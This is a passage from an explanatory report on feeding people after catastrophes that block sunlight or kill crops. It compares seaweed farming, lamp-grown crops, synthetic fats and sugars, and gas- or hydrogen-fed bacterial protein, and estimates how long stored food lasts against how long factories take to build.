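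Seaweed would grow best within about 25 degrees of the equator. Hinge and colleagues estimate yields of around 22 dry tonnes per hectare in Angola and Peru, 19.5 in Nigeria and 12.5 in Indonesia. A strip of the equatorial Pacific would also be very productive, but it is deep and far from land. China, now one of the largest producers, would have much lower yields. In *Seaweed* (2023), an interview published by the European Geosciences Union, Jehn said that most waters around Europe would be too cold. *Seaweed may be the key to feeding the world during nuclear winter* (2024), from Louisiana State University, lists the east coast of the United States as a promising site, but nearly all of that coast lies north of the band where Hinge and colleagues find high yields.

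These yield and cost estimates all come from one simulation of a single species. Hinge and colleagues describe it as the only published study of how seaweed would grow after a sudden loss of sunlight.

### How quickly could farms expand?

Jehn and colleagues calculate that seaweed farms could produce the equivalent of 45 per cent of humanity's calorie needs within 9 to 14 months. World production of algae, nearly all of it seaweed, was 37.8 million tonnes in 2022 (FAO, 2026) and 40 million tonnes in 2024 (Eastleigh Voice, *Africa faces fish supply challenge despite record global production, UN report warns*, 2026). These are wet weights, and fresh Gracilaria is only 11 per cent dry matter. Today's output would have to grow almost 300-fold in about a year to reach the target, but it has recently grown by around 3 per cent a year.

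| Seaweed supply | Dry tonnes a year | Area of sea, hectares | Share of human calorie needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| World production in 2024 | 4 million | 160,000 (in 2015) | 0.15% |
| The 10 per cent case in Hinge and colleagues | 280 million | 15 million | 10% |
| All that farms could produce for under $1,000 a dry tonne | 750 million | 55 million | 26% |
| The target in Jehn and colleagues | 1,300 million | 40–140 million | 45% |

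The shares assume that people could use all 2,232 kilocalories in a kilogram of dry seaweed. The area for the last target follows from the range of simulated yields, and the upper figure is only about 0.4 per cent of the ocean.

New farms need seed from existing ones. *Seaweed Scale-Up Model*, which documents the second part of the simulation, explains that builders add a fixed area of farm each day. Each harvest first stocks any empty farms, and people eat the rest. If a fifth of the crop is lost, one mature hectare provides enough seed for 2.4 hectares. Expanding from 160,000 hectares to 15 million would then take a little over five harvests, or about five months at the best sites and sixteen months at sites where seaweed grows by 5 per cent a day. This optimistically assumes that all of today's farms could supply suitable seed, though many grow other species and many are in waters that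 would become too cold.

Jehn and colleagues find that the main limit is how fast people can build farms, which depends heavily on the supply of rope. If the lines were a metre apart, 15 million hectares would need 150 million kilometres of rope. Thin polypropylene rope of that length would weigh about 2.6 million tonnes, under 1 per cent of the plastic the world makes each year. Finding enough machines to spin the fibre and twist it into rope would probably be harder than finding the plastic. In an earlier draft of their paper, Hinge and colleagues warn that rope could run short if industry failed, and suggest using cloth from old clothes.

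Much of the 45 per cent would not be food for people. Live Science's *Mass starvation after nuclear war could be partially averted with one specific food* breaks it down into 15 per cent of the food that people eat now, 10 per cent of animal feed and 50 per cent of biofuel. Seaweed used as fuel saves lives only if it frees crops for people to eat. The rationing plans for a nuclear winter already include ending biofuel production from crops within months, so replacing that fuel would add little food. The 15 per cent, plus any milk and meat from the feed, is therefore a better measure of what seaweed could contribute.

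### How much seaweed can people eat?

A person would have to eat 94 grams of dry seaweed a day, or about 860 grams fresh, to get a tenth of their calories. That much Gracilaria would also provide 9 to 18 grams of protein, up to a third of an adult's needs, which would make it a good complement to wood sugar.

Eating much more is risky because too much iodine can disrupt the thyroid gland. UP MSI puts the limit at 10 to 15 per cent of the diet. American guidelines set a safe maximum of 1,100 micrograms of iodine a day for adults, so someone eating 94 grams of seaweed a day would need it to contain less than about 12 micrograms per gram. Some kelps contain more than a hundred times as much. Boiling removes a lot of the iodine and some of the nutrients. Seaweed also holds salt, which people can partly rinse off if they have fresh water to spare.

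People may not absorb all the calories in seaweed. Much of the carbohydrate in Gracilaria is agar, a fibre that people barely digest. East Asian populations tend to have gut bacteria that break down seaweed better, while people in some of the best growing areas, such as West Africa, rarely eat it.

Most of the crop also needs drying, since fresh seaweed spoils quickly and is expensive to transport. Hinge and colleagues estimate that an industrial dryer uses 10 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of dry seaweed, almost four times the energy in the food. Drying in the open air takes no fuel, but in a nuclear winter the air would be too humid in most high-yielding areas. Drying enough for a tenth of the world's calories would take about 350 million tonnes of coal a year, or 4 per cent of what the world now mines. A wood-fired kiln is simpler but would roughly double the cost of drying. People who live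 beside a farm could eat the seaweed fresh.

### What could fishing add?

Fish supply few calories but about 7 per cent of the protein that humanity needs, according to García Martínez and colleagues. They cite models in which a 150 Tg winter reduces the catch by about 29 per cent, because less plankton leaves less food for fish.

After a nuclear war, fleets that fished harder could increase their catch by up to 30 per cent for a year or two, but the catch could then fall by as much as 70 per cent, according to *Marine wild-capture fisheries after nuclear war* (2020). If governments had let fish stocks recover before the war, the extra fish could briefly replace around 43 per cent of today's animal protein, give or take 35 percentage points. But the share of stocks fished sustainably has fallen to a new low of 62.4 per cent, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades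 now almost on par* (2026).

Fish could matter far more to a small coastal community than they do on average. A few hundred people with nets and rowing boats could get much of their protein from the sea if the water stayed fit for fish.

### Seaweed in a hotter sea

Gracilaria tikvahiae does well between 20 and 30 °C, according to figures that Hinge and colleagues cite. Much of the tropical ocean is already at 27 to 30 °C. Those waters could cool by 6 °C and stay within the seaweed's range, but 3 °C of warming would push many of the best sites above 30 °C.

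Heat has already harmed other seaweed species. In Zanzibar, cottonii, a valuable red seaweed, has repeatedly died in shallow lagoons when the water gets too hot. Heat and low salinity also encourage "ice-ice", a disease that turns the branches white until they break off. Kelps, which are mostly cool-water seaweeds, have suffered larger losses. A marine heatwave in 2011 wiped out kelp forests along about 100 kilometres of the Western Australian coast. In northern California, more than 90 per cent of the bull kelp disappeared after the heatwave that began in 2014, partly because sea urchins multiplied and ate what was left. Live Science describes the crop in the nuclear winter study as kelp, which would be a particularly poor choice for a warming sea.

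Warming would also reverse the improvement in nutrients. A hotter surface layer is lighter, so wind mixes it less easily with the water below, and the nutrients stay in the depths. Farms near river mouths would be less affected because rivers bring nutrients from the land. Coasts such as Peru's would also be less affected, because wind pushes the surface water out to sea and deeper water rises to replace it. Even there, the surface layer can become so warm and thick that the rising water contains few nutrients. This happens off Peru during El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, and the anchovy catch can collapse.

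Farmers could respond by moving towards the poles. Water that is now 12 °C would be within Gracilaria's range after 12 °C of warming, and a crop that matures in one to three months is easy to relocate if some seed survives. UP MSI keeps a gene bank and is breeding tropical seaweeds that tolerate climate change and disease. But one severe heatwave could destroy the crop and the seed if every farm in a region grew the same variety.

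### Acid, oxygen and poison

Acidification would probably harm shellfish more than seaweed. When carbon dioxide dissolves in seawater, it forms an acid, which makes it harder for oysters and corals to build their shells and skeletons. Seaweed uses carbon dioxide to grow, and Hinge and colleagues describe it as resilient to changes in acidity. An AI economy powered by fusion or sunlight might not acidify the ocean much, unless it burned fossil fuels or made enormous amounts of cement.

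Low oxygen is mainly a danger to animals. Seawater holds about a sixth less oxygen at 25 °C than at 15 °C, and stronger layering stops fresh oxygen from reaching the depths. Fish also need more oxygen when they are warm. Seaweed produces its own oxygen in daylight. LSU suggests that seaweed farms could help shrink oxygen-starved areas like the one in the Gulf of Mexico by absorbing the excess fertiliser that causes them. In 2025, a toxic algal bloom that followed a marine heatwave off South Australia killed animals of hundreds of species, including fish. A community that depended on both fish and seaweed could therefore lose the fish first.

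Pollution could make seaweed inedible without killing it. Seaweed absorbs arsenic, cadmium and lead from the water. Hijiki, a brown seaweed popular in Japan, contains so much arsenic that British food authorities advise people not to eat it. A farm near a mine or smelter might produce seaweed that looked healthy but slowly poisoned the people who ate it, and survivors without a laboratory might not find out why they were ill. Mud from dredging or mining could also block the light seaweed needs to grow.

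Changes in salinity would matter most close to their source. Desalination plants discharge very salty water, melting ice can make the sea fresher, and diverting rivers can make it fresher or saltier. Farmers already grow some kinds of Gracilaria in brackish ponds, so they would have some choice of species.

### Competition for the coast

Hinge and colleagues look for sites in water less than 100 metres deep and within 46 kilometres of a port. The same places would be useful for factories and power stations, because of the access to shipping and cooling water. Seaweed can grow further out, but farmers would need bigger boats and stronger moorings, which are hard to get without industry.

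Waste heat from an AI economy's cooling systems could overheat seaweed farms long before it warmed the planet. Warmer-than-normal sea loses extra heat to the air, very roughly 40 watts per square metre for each degree. Keeping 15 million hectares of coastal water 3 °C too warm would therefore take about 18 terawatts, close to humanity's present energy use, whereas warming the whole planet by that much would take thousands of terawatts. The coastal figure would be higher in practice because currents would carry some of the heat away. But an AI economy no larger than today's human economy could ruin many of the best sites if it released its heat there.

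Seaweed is therefore a good backup when the sky darkens and the sea stays clean, and it could feed some coastal communities if industry failed but the climate did not change. It would be much less useful if an AI economy kept heating the planet. At 15 °C of warming, most refuges would be high plateaus far from the sea. The water around Greenland and Antarctica might be warm enough for Gracilaria, but the winters would be as dark as they are now, so people would have to dry several months' food each summer with very little wood to burn.

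## How much energy does it take to make food without sunlight?

Factories could make food during a polar winter, under a dark sky or inside a sealed shelter, but they would need a lot of energy. A daily diet of 2,100 kilocalories contains 2.4 kilowatt-hours. The world generates about 32,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 10.6 kilowatt-hours per person per day. A process that turned electricity into food without loss could feed everyone on just under a quarter of that supply. Real processes lose most of the energy, and some lose nearly all of it.

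Richards compares the options for the disaster used for the wood-sugar estimates, in which every crop in the United States suddenly dies. In the strictest version, nobody can grow new crops outdoors, catch fish, harvest wild plants or import food. People, the power grid and factories are unharmed. The United States has large food stores and varied industry, so a response that failed there would probably fail anywhere.

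For each food, Richards calculates what it would take to supply 332 million Americans with all their calories from that food alone. If it would take more electricity or raw material than the country now produces, the food is probably a poor choice in an emergency. This is a quick way to identify foods that would first require whole new industries. However, nobody could live on any one of these foods, and Richards acknowledges that the method could miss a good combination.

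### Plants under lamps

Growing crops indoors is the most familiar method and by far the most wasteful. Lamps turn part of their electricity into heat instead of light, and the plants fail to turn most of that light into food, as they do in a field. Richards cites a model of an optimised indoor wheat farm that uses 393 kilowatt-hours to grow each dry kilogram of grain, which contains 3.9 kilowatt-hours of food energy, so about 1 per cent of the electricity ends up in food. Feeding the country this way would take almost seven times its present electricity output, not counting power for cooling and ventilation.

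Even with sunlight, high-tech greenhouses with climate control and dehumidifiers would need between 114 and 125 per cent of the electricity the country generates. Simple greenhouses use very little electricity, but their open vents would let in whatever had killed the crops outside.

Single-celled algae need less energy than land crops because they convert light into living matter three or four times as efficiently as most land plants, and nearly the whole cell is edible. If 4 per cent of the electricity became food, algae under lamps would need about 1.7 times the national electricity output. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the heat from the lamps and the power for pumping and harvesting. Algae also need fertiliser. On one set of assumptions, growing enough spirulina would take 35 times as much potassium as the United States produces, while a different species with better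 recycling would need twice US production.

### Fat and sugar from chemical plants

Chemists can make edible fat without any living thing. They turn coal or natural gas into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which react over a catalyst to form wax. Oxygen converts the wax into fatty acids, which react with glycerol to form fat. Germany made margarine from coal this way during the Second World War, and some soldiers reportedly ate up to 700 kilocalories of it a day.

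The wartime process turned only 1.6 to 4.3 per cent of the coal's mass into food, by an old NASA estimate. The company Savor reports much better yields, and Richards calculates from its figures that 7 or 8 per cent of American natural gas could supply all the country's calories as fat. The other ingredients are the bottleneck. American glycerol is a by-product of biodiesel, which comes from crops. Making glycerol from petroleum would take about twice the chlorine that the country now produces, and American factories make very little of the wax. Small amounts of synthetic fat look feasible and would be valuable in a diet of protein powder.

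Fat can also be made from carbon dioxide, but the energy has to come from another source because carbon dioxide can't be burnt for energy. Capturing it and turning it into hydrocarbons takes about eight times as much energy as turning hydrocarbons into fat. *Power-to-food* (García Martínez, Lazouski and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of making food from carbon dioxide and found that their efficiencies differ by orders of magnitude. Synthetic fats and hydrogen-fed bacteria were the most efficient, with more than 10 per cent of the energy ending up in food.

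Sugar is harder to make because its atoms need the right three-dimensional arrangement. Four of the carbon atoms in glucose can each take two forms, so a reaction that favoured neither form would produce edible glucose about one time in 16. The process that Richards considers most promising uses electricity to turn carbon dioxide and water into formaldehyde, then combines the formaldehyde into sugar. At its estimated maximum efficiency of 20 per cent, it could feed the United States on about a third of the country's electricity.

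A more realistic efficiency is about 4 per cent. Richards's main text gives the electricity needed at that efficiency as over twice the national output, while the table gives about 1.7 times. The table's figure is correct for 4 per cent, and the higher one would fit an efficiency of about 3 per cent, which appears elsewhere in the appendices. Carbon dioxide would also be a problem, because laboratory experiments captured so little of the carbon in a usable form that feeding the country would consume over 3 billion tonnes of the gas a year, more than half of what the country emits. García Martínez, Lazouski and colleagues also think synthetic carbohydrates are unlikely to be competitive.

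Synthetic protein is even further off. People must get nine amino acids from food, and industry makes only one of them, methionine, without using living things.

### Bacteria fed on natural gas

Some bacteria in swamps and tundra live on methane, the main component of natural gas. They use it as both fuel and building material, so they need no light. The food industry calls the dried bacteria single-cell protein, although they also contain fat, carbohydrate and vitamins.

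García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Methane Single Cell Protein*, describe a typical factory. Methane, oxygen, ammonia and minerals flow continuously into a tank of water in which the bacteria multiply. The bacteria build new cells from about half of the carbon and breathe out the rest as carbon dioxide:

CH₄ + 1.45 O₂ + 0.10 NH₃ → 0.52 cell material + 0.48 CO₂ + 1.69 H₂O

A kilogram of methane yields about 0.8 kilograms of dry bacterial cells. The bacteria grow in tanks containing methane and oxygen, a mixture that can explode. The liquid leaving the tank is only 1 to 3 per cent bacteria, so most of the later work is removing water. Operators first heat the liquid to 60 or 70 °C, which activates enzymes inside the bacteria that break down their RNA. The fragments leak out of the cells and leave with the water. Machines then break the cells open, to make them easier to digest,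 and dry them to a powder.

Unibio, a Danish producer, uses 1.52 kilograms of natural gas for each kilogram of product, so roughly a fifth of the energy in the gas ends up in food. Most of the rest becomes heat. In a factory model that Richards developed with the company Synonym Bio, chillers use 55 per cent of the electricity, and separating oxygen from air uses another 28 per cent.

Feeding the United States on these bacteria would take 73 million tonnes a year, allowing for 13 per cent waste. The bacteria would consume about 13 per cent of the country's natural gas, and running the factories would bring the total to 16 per cent. The factories would also use 6 per cent of the country's electricity, assuming efficient chillers. An earlier published estimate of 11 kilowatt-hours per kilogram would raise that share to 19 per cent. Even that is far less electricity than lamps would use, and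 industry already produces the gas.

Richards estimates that the country's gas reserves could feed its present population for over five centuries. Making the food would take 16 per cent of current gas production each year, so five centuries of food would use about 80 years of current production. The estimate therefore holds only if people stop burning most of the gas for other purposes. If an AI economy took over the gas fields and doubled production every year, it would use up the same amount in under seven years.

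Feeding everyone on bacteria grown on natural gas would take roughly all the gas the world now produces. The United States is unusually well supplied, since it produces about a quarter of that gas and has 4 per cent of the world's people.

Supplying only protein would be much easier. An adult could get 60 grams of protein from about 86 grams of powder, a sixth of the amount needed for a full diet. García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues find that gas that producers now burn off, vent or pump back underground could cover most of the world's protein needs. They expect the powder to cost $3 to $5 per kilogram in shops, so 86 grams would cost 26 to 43 cents.

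### Bacteria fed on hydrogen

Where there is no natural gas, bacteria can live on carbon dioxide from the air and hydrogen that electrolysers split from water, as in the solar-powered design that needs little land. *Potential of microbial protein from hydrogen for preventing mass starvation* (García Martínez, Egbejimba and colleagues, 2021) assessed these bacteria as a food for catastrophes. The bacteria combine some of the hydrogen with oxygen to release energy, then use that energy and the remaining hydrogen to build cells from the carbon dioxide. They fix the carbon through the same chemical cycle that plants use.

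Based on the efficiencies Leger and colleagues give for each step, about 24 of every 100 kilowatt-hours the factory uses go to supplying nutrients, stirring and cooling the tanks, and processing the cells. Another 9 go to capturing carbon dioxide, and the other 67 go to the electrolyser.

| Stage | Kilowatt-hours left |
|---|---|
| Electricity supplied | 100 |
| Electricity that reaches the electrolyser | 67 |
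| Energy in the hydrogen | 47 |
| Energy in the bacteria | 15 |
| Energy in the purified protein | 8 |

The biggest loss occurs inside the bacteria, which in the laboratory use about two-thirds of the hydrogen's energy to grow. *Microbes*, a 2021 review, gives a yield of 2.4 kilograms of dry cells per kilogram of hydrogen, or about 36 per cent efficiency, which is within the range that Leger and colleagues report. Larger tanks are unlikely to raise the yield much, because the bacteria's chemistry determines it. Better electrolysers could reduce the energy lost in making the hydrogen.

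The loss at the last step is easier to avoid. Leger and colleagues assume that the factory keeps only the protein and throws away the fat and carbohydrate along with the nucleic acids. Heat treatment removes mainly RNA, so a factory that used it should keep more of the food. If people ate nearly the whole cell, the overall efficiency would be closer to 15 per cent. In *Power-to-food*, García Martínez and colleagues report an efficiency of over 10 per cent, which lies between the figures for protein alone and for nearly the whole cell.

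If hydrogen-fed bacteria supplied all of America's calories, electrolysis alone would take 41 per cent of the country's electricity, according to Richards. Making the hydrogen from natural gas instead would take 12 per cent of the gas supply. Feeding the gas directly to bacteria would take about as much gas and require less equipment. A country with plenty of gas therefore has little reason to use hydrogen, which is more useful to a community that has electricity and water but no gas field.

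Another method feeds microbes on acetate, a form of the acid in vinegar. Hann, Overa and colleagues used electricity to turn carbon dioxide into acetate, with 57 per cent of the converted carbon ending up as acetate. They then grew yeast, a mushroom-producing fungus and a green alga on it in the dark. Nine crop plants could also absorb some carbon from acetate, but this is far from growing a harvest without light. The method could add variety to a diet of bacteria.

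### How much electricity would one diet take?

Dividing 2.4 kilowatt-hours by each method's efficiency gives the electricity needed to feed one person for a day. The last column shows the total for 8.3 billion people relative to the world's current electricity output.

| Food | Electricity that becomes food | Kilowatt-hours per person per day | Multiple of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat under lamps | 1% | 250 | 24 |
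| Algae under lamps, ignoring most losses | 4% | 61 | 6 |
| Sugar from carbon dioxide, realistic | 4% | 61 | 6 |
| Sugar from carbon dioxide, estimated maximum | 20% | 12 | 1.2 |
| Hydrogen-fed bacteria, purified protein | 8% | 30 | 2.8 |
| Hydrogen-fed bacteria or synthetic fat | 10% | 24 | 2.3 |
| Gas-fed bacteria | Energy comes mainly from gas | 2 | 0.2, plus nearly all the world's gas |

Only the gas-fed bacteria, which get most of their energy from sources other than electricity, could feed the whole world on its present electricity supply. The United States generates about 35 kilowatt-hours per person per day, so it could in principle run on hydrogen-fed bacteria by giving up most other uses of electricity, but most countries could not. The figure for gas-fed bacteria includes wasted food and the others do not, so the real gap between them is slightly larger than the table shows.

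A community of a thousand people would need about 1.2 megawatts to feed itself on purified protein from hydrogen-fed bacteria, roughly the average output of one large wind turbine on land. Wheat grown under lamps would take more than 10 megawatts.

Nearly all of this electricity would end up as heat. That would be useful in a polar winter, but in a shelter on an overheated planet the heat would have to be removed. Lamps for growing wheat would release about 10 kilowatts per person, a hundred times as much heat as the person's own body, and air conditioning would take another 3.5 kilowatts per person to remove it. Hydrogen-fed bacteria would release about an eighth as much heat, and their tanks and electrolysers could stand outside the living quarters. For people trying to survive extreme heat, this may be a stronger reason to choose bacteria than the saving in electricity.

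### What companies make now

Factories have made single-cell protein in large amounts before, mostly for farm animals. In the 1980s Imperial Chemical Industries ran a British plant that could make up to 75,000 tonnes a year from methanol, a liquid fuel, until changing economic conditions made the business unattractive. Some Soviet plants made around 100,000 tonnes a year from petroleum wax. In 1995 the European Union approved bacteria grown on natural gas as feed for pigs, calves and salmon. A typical commercial gas-fed plant now makes 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year, according to García Martínez and colleagues' study of methane protein.

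Production for people is much smaller. Chemistry World describes fermentation as the dominant strategy for turning carbon dioxide into food, but the industry has only just reached commercial scale. In 2024 the Finnish company Solar Foods opened what Refractor, a technology news site, reported was the first commercial-scale factory to make protein from air and electricity. Regulators in Singapore had already approved the company's hydrogen-fed bacteria as human food. The factory was designed to make about 160 tonnes a year. Richards calculates that a person living entirely on such bacteria would eat 207 kilograms a year, so the factory could fully feed fewer than 800 people.

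Companies sell the powder as a protein ingredient, so they have had no reason to develop a complete food. Today's products would make a poor diet on their own, and building hundreds of factories to make them would take time as well as energy.

### Could people live on bacteria?

The first danger is gout from nucleic acids, the DNA and RNA that make up 8 to 12 per cent of untreated bacterial protein. According to García Martínez and colleagues, the recommended maximum is 4 grams of nucleic acids a day, the amount in 234 kilocalories of untreated bacteria. Their factory design would reduce the nucleic acid content to 2 per cent. That would be safe in a mixed diet, but someone who got all their calories from the powder would eat about 540 grams a day, including nearly 11 grams of nucleic acids. To be safe as a full diet, the powder could contain at most about 0.7 per cent nucleic acids. Unibio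 says it has a method that gets below 1 per cent.

A diet of Unibio's powder would also contain 381 grams of protein a day, about twice what a light adult is thought to tolerate long term. Richards points out that Inuit men once averaged 370 grams, though they ate more food in total. The powder would supply 49 milligrams of copper, nearly five times the recommended limit. One man reportedly needed a liver transplant after taking 30 milligrams a day, but people in three Massachusetts towns drank water with high levels of copper for at least two years without obvious harm. Other methane-eating bacteria contain far less copper and protein, so breeders might solve both problems by choosing a different strain.

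The missing nutrients could be harder to supply. García Martínez and colleagues write that methane protein contains significant amounts of essential fatty acids, the omega-3 and omega-6 fats that the body cannot make. Unibio's figures for its own product do not support this. They list neither fat by name, and Richards calculates that even if all the unidentified fat were essential, a full diet of the product would supply at most 1.2 grams a day, when people need more than 11. The product also contains too little vitamin A and E, and appears to contain no vitamin C or K.

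Some of these gaps are easy to fill. Factories already make vitamin C from glucose, and Americans would need so little that the country's stored sugar could make enough for 40 years. A person could get enough omega-3 from 43 to 72 grams of dried duckweed a day. If duckweed grew as efficiently as algae do under lamps, growing that much would take only 2 or 3 kilowatt-hours. The fungus in Quorn would also provide omega-3, but it needs sugar. Synthetic fat would dilute the protein but might not contain the essential fats.

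No population has lived mainly on bacteria, so the long-term effects are unknown. A community could probably survive on bacteria, duckweed and vitamin pills, but it would have to keep several processes working, and the failure of even a minor one could eventually make everyone ill.

Bacteria need fertiliser too, so fermentation depends more on supply chains than Chemistry World suggests. The magazine describes it as independent of climate, arable land, sunlight and most supply chains. Feeding the United States with gas-fed bacteria would take about three times the pure ammonia the country now makes, all its potassium hydroxide and 62 per cent of its phosphoric acid. In Richards's scenario, farms no longer need fertiliser, and diverting all the country's nitrogen fertiliser to the bacteria would provide enough nitrogen for about 93 per cent of the food. Strains with less protein would need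 less nitrogen.

The bacteria also need traces of metals such as cobalt, zinc and nickel. Published recipes differ so much that nobody knows the minimum amounts for large-scale production. A sealed community could store years' worth of these metals, but nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium would take up much more space. It could recover much of these three nutrients from urine, but would then have more tanks, filters and pumps to maintain.

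## Could the new foods be ready before stored food runs out?

Nobody has yet built factories that could feed a whole country on bacteria, or seaweed farms and greenhouses on the scale that the nuclear winter plans require, so people would have to live on stored food while they built them. If a growing AI economy caused the shortage, how fast it grew would also matter, because it would be competing for the same steel, machinery and builders.

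### How long would stored food last?

Richards estimates that stored food could feed the United States for about 22 months if every crop died in September, and for almost 70 months after a disaster in December. Maize and soybeans supply nearly 78 per cent of the calories in American crops, and farmers harvest both in the autumn, so stocks are lowest just before the harvest. Both estimates assume that strict rationing, at 2,100 kilocalories per person per day, starts immediately. Waste would have to fall from about a third of food to 13 per cent, and no grain could go to animals or fuel.

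Nearly all of this reserve is grain and other crops. The meat on the country's chickens, pigs and cattle would feed people for about 165 days, but most of it would spoil. At normal speed, slaughterhouses would need 60 days to kill and process the chickens, 214 for the pigs and nearly three years for the cattle, while animals without feed would starve in about ten days. Richards guesses that people could save 30 per cent of the meat. More fishing, and sugar from converted paper mills and breweries, could extend the food supply from 22 months to about 26.

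Most large countries have much less stored food than the United States. Richards uses harvest-time stocks, a method that gives the United States only 18 months, and finds 21 months of food in Indonesia, 20 in China, 9 in Russia, 7 in Mexico and 6 in Brazil. India, Pakistan and Bangladesh have about 4 months each, and Nigeria has 3. If the world had six months of food stored, China would hold more than half of it, so how long the average person could eat would depend heavily on whether China exported any.

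A warning helps most if it comes just before a harvest. If Americans learned in September that all crops would die at the end of November, they could ration for three months and still harvest the maize and soybeans. In December they would have about 100 months of crops instead of 70. Three months' warning in March would add much less.

### How long would the factories take to build?

Replacing all of America's food with gas-fed bacteria would take just over 700 factories, each making 100,000 tonnes a year. Richards puts the total cost at about $530 billion, or 1.9 per cent of American GDP. The equipment would need stainless steel equal to about 53 per cent of a year's production. Recycled steel makes up about 60 per cent of the American supply, so builders could manage without imported nickel and chromium.

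Time is a bigger problem than money or steel. Synonym Bio's engineers drew up a schedule for one plant, using delivery times quoted by equipment makers. The first plant of its kind would take almost 50 months to reach full production, and a repeat would take about 42. Most of that time goes to design, waiting for large equipment, construction, testing, and starting up the parts of the plant one after another.

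Speeding up a single step saves little time, because much of the work happens in parallel. Faster deliveries alone save no time, and waiving permits alone saves none for a first plant. Cutting construction time by two-thirds saves a first plant only 2.7 months, because other tasks still take as long as before. For a first plant, the individual savings from all the changes Richards considers add up to about 9 months, but making the changes together would save 20.7 months. A first plant would then take 28.8 months and a repeat plant 22.4.

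Construction would be faster because crews would work around the clock. A site that runs 168 hours a week instead of 40 has 4.2 times as many working hours. Crews get about 25 per cent less done per hour because of frequent handovers, so the site does 3.15 times as much work each week and finishes in 32 per cent of the time. The other savings are less well supported. Richards calls the assumed cut in delivery times a placeholder and expects some of the assumptions to prove unrealistic when hundreds of sites need the same things at once.

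A repeat plant takes 22.4 months, which is quicker than a first plant only because its engineers have learned from an earlier one. If crews started 700 plants in the same month with none to copy, each would take as long as a first plant, and a country with 22 months of stored food would run out nearly seven months before they reached full production. Fish and wood sugar would cover about four of those months.

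People could cover the rest by eating less. At 1,600 kilocalories a day, 22 months of food would last almost 29 months. The Minnesota volunteers ate that little only at the bottom of their range, and people would have to keep it up for five times as long as the volunteers did. But Americans would start with more weight to lose, because the average adult weighs about 84 kilograms and could lose 30 before becoming underweight. After a December disaster, people wouldn't need to eat less, because even the slowest schedule would leave about 20 months to spare.

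Richards concludes that American manufacturers could probably make the equipment in time. However, the plants would need about 16 times as many spray dryers, by value, as American makers sell in a year, and over 60 times as many industrial chillers, so other companies would have to switch to making them. The American machinery industry's total annual sales are about three times the value of all the equipment needed, so the capacity may exist, but nobody knows how fast companies could switch.

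In 2020 a Ford parts factory that had never produced ventilators made 50,000 of them in five months. But a ventilator is a small device, and a fermentation plant is more like a chemical works. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, that the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War, despite enormous government spending.

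### How quickly could the world produce each food?

García Martínez and colleagues estimated in their 2022 study of methane protein that gas-fed bacteria could supply 7 to 11 per cent of the world's protein after one year and all of it after 2.5 to 4.5 years. Their model limits spending to $489 billion a year, the amount that the chemical, power, paper, beverage and similar industries normally invest. That pays for about a thousand large plants a year. At that rate, supplying all of humanity's calories would take ten years.

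In the model, the new foods could supply those calories in just over a year if the whole construction industry joined in, at a cost of $6.1 trillion. The world spends about $12 trillion a year on construction. The researchers consider their spending limit cautious because they do not know how many workers could retrain.

But their building times look optimistic. A formula fitted to past factories gives 87 weeks for one plant, or 27 weeks if work continues around the clock, with full production about 13 months after the disaster. Synonym's schedule for a hurried first plant is more than twice as long. If plants took 28.8 months and spending stayed the same, the world would have enough protein after roughly four to six years. Richards also expects each plant to cost $753 million, compared with $481 million in the 2022 model, so the same budget would pay for fewer plants.

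| Food | How fast supply could grow | Basis | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood sugar from converted factories | Starts after 6 months, then about a quarter of US calories | Assumed start date | Richards |
| Relocated crops | Better harvests after 10 months | Assumption in a food model | Rivers and colleagues |
| Seaweed | Equivalent of 45% of calorie needs in 9–14 months, much of it as feed and fuel | Growth model | Jehn and colleagues |
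| Greenhouses | About 30% of food needs after the first year | Construction model | García Martínez and colleagues |
| Gas-fed protein, world | All protein needs in 2.5–4.5 years | Cost and construction model | García Martínez and colleagues |
| Gas-fed protein, one US plant | 22–50 months to full production | Engineers' schedule and suppliers' quotes | Richards |

The foods that could expand fastest are mostly low in protein, so factories that grow protein from gas-fed bacteria would still be worth building even though they would arrive late. García Martínez and colleagues recommend building only enough of them to meet protein needs and getting the remaining calories from faster sources. They expect newly built wood-sugar factories to be slower than gas-fed protein, so wood sugar could start quickly only in existing factories that people can convert.

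Farmers could also plant more land. In their 2025 review, García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that the world could double its cropland in less than a year by clearing young forest, ploughing up pasture and replacing crops such as cotton and tobacco. The main limit would be the supply of bulldozers and forestry machines, many of which are in northern countries where little would grow in a nuclear winter. ALLFED also reports a newer simulation in which relocating crops roughly doubles world food production in the worst years, a larger gain than Rivers and colleagues found. The report doesn't cover how fast farmers could make the change.

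### Has anyone tested these speeds?

None of the speeds in the table comes from a trial of emergency expansion. People already farm seaweed, build greenhouses and grow bacteria on gas, so the methods work, but no one has expanded them this fast. The world had about 1.3 million hectares of food greenhouses in 2019, and the nuclear winter plan requires 190 million. García Martínez and colleagues would like to see these trials: a gas-fed protein plant built around the clock, a paper mill converted to make sugar, a rapid expansion of seaweed farming, and a test of how well farmers cope when they all switch to an unfamiliar crop at once.

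Preparation has so far consisted mostly of reports. Researchers have proposed national plans for Argentina and New Zealand, and another researcher has called for one in Norway. The Argentine plan covers rationing and price controls as well as new foods. In 2025 ALLFED worked with the United Nations disaster agency, made contacts among Japanese policymakers and began a project on American policy. It also had to halve its budget because its main funder cut support. According to its *Resilient food solutions*, ALLFED has assessed options for pilot projects in the countries best suited to them.

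A single full-size plant might be the most useful thing to build in advance. On Synonym's hurried schedule, engineers could learn from it and finish the others about six months sooner, enough to close most of the gap after a September disaster. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that it could also supply up to 2.6 million people with protein from the first day. In normal times it could make animal feed for sale, though it would need extra equipment to remove nucleic acids before people could safely eat much of its product.

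### How fast could automated industry grow?

Factory robots are common, but their number is not yet growing quickly. Deloitte, a consultancy, predicted that the number installed worldwide would pass 5 million in 2025 and could reach 5.5 million in 2026. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, and that production doubles only about every eight years. Production of humanoid robots doubles every six months, but manufacturers made only about 16,000 in 2025. Most went to research or marketing, because they could do little useful work.

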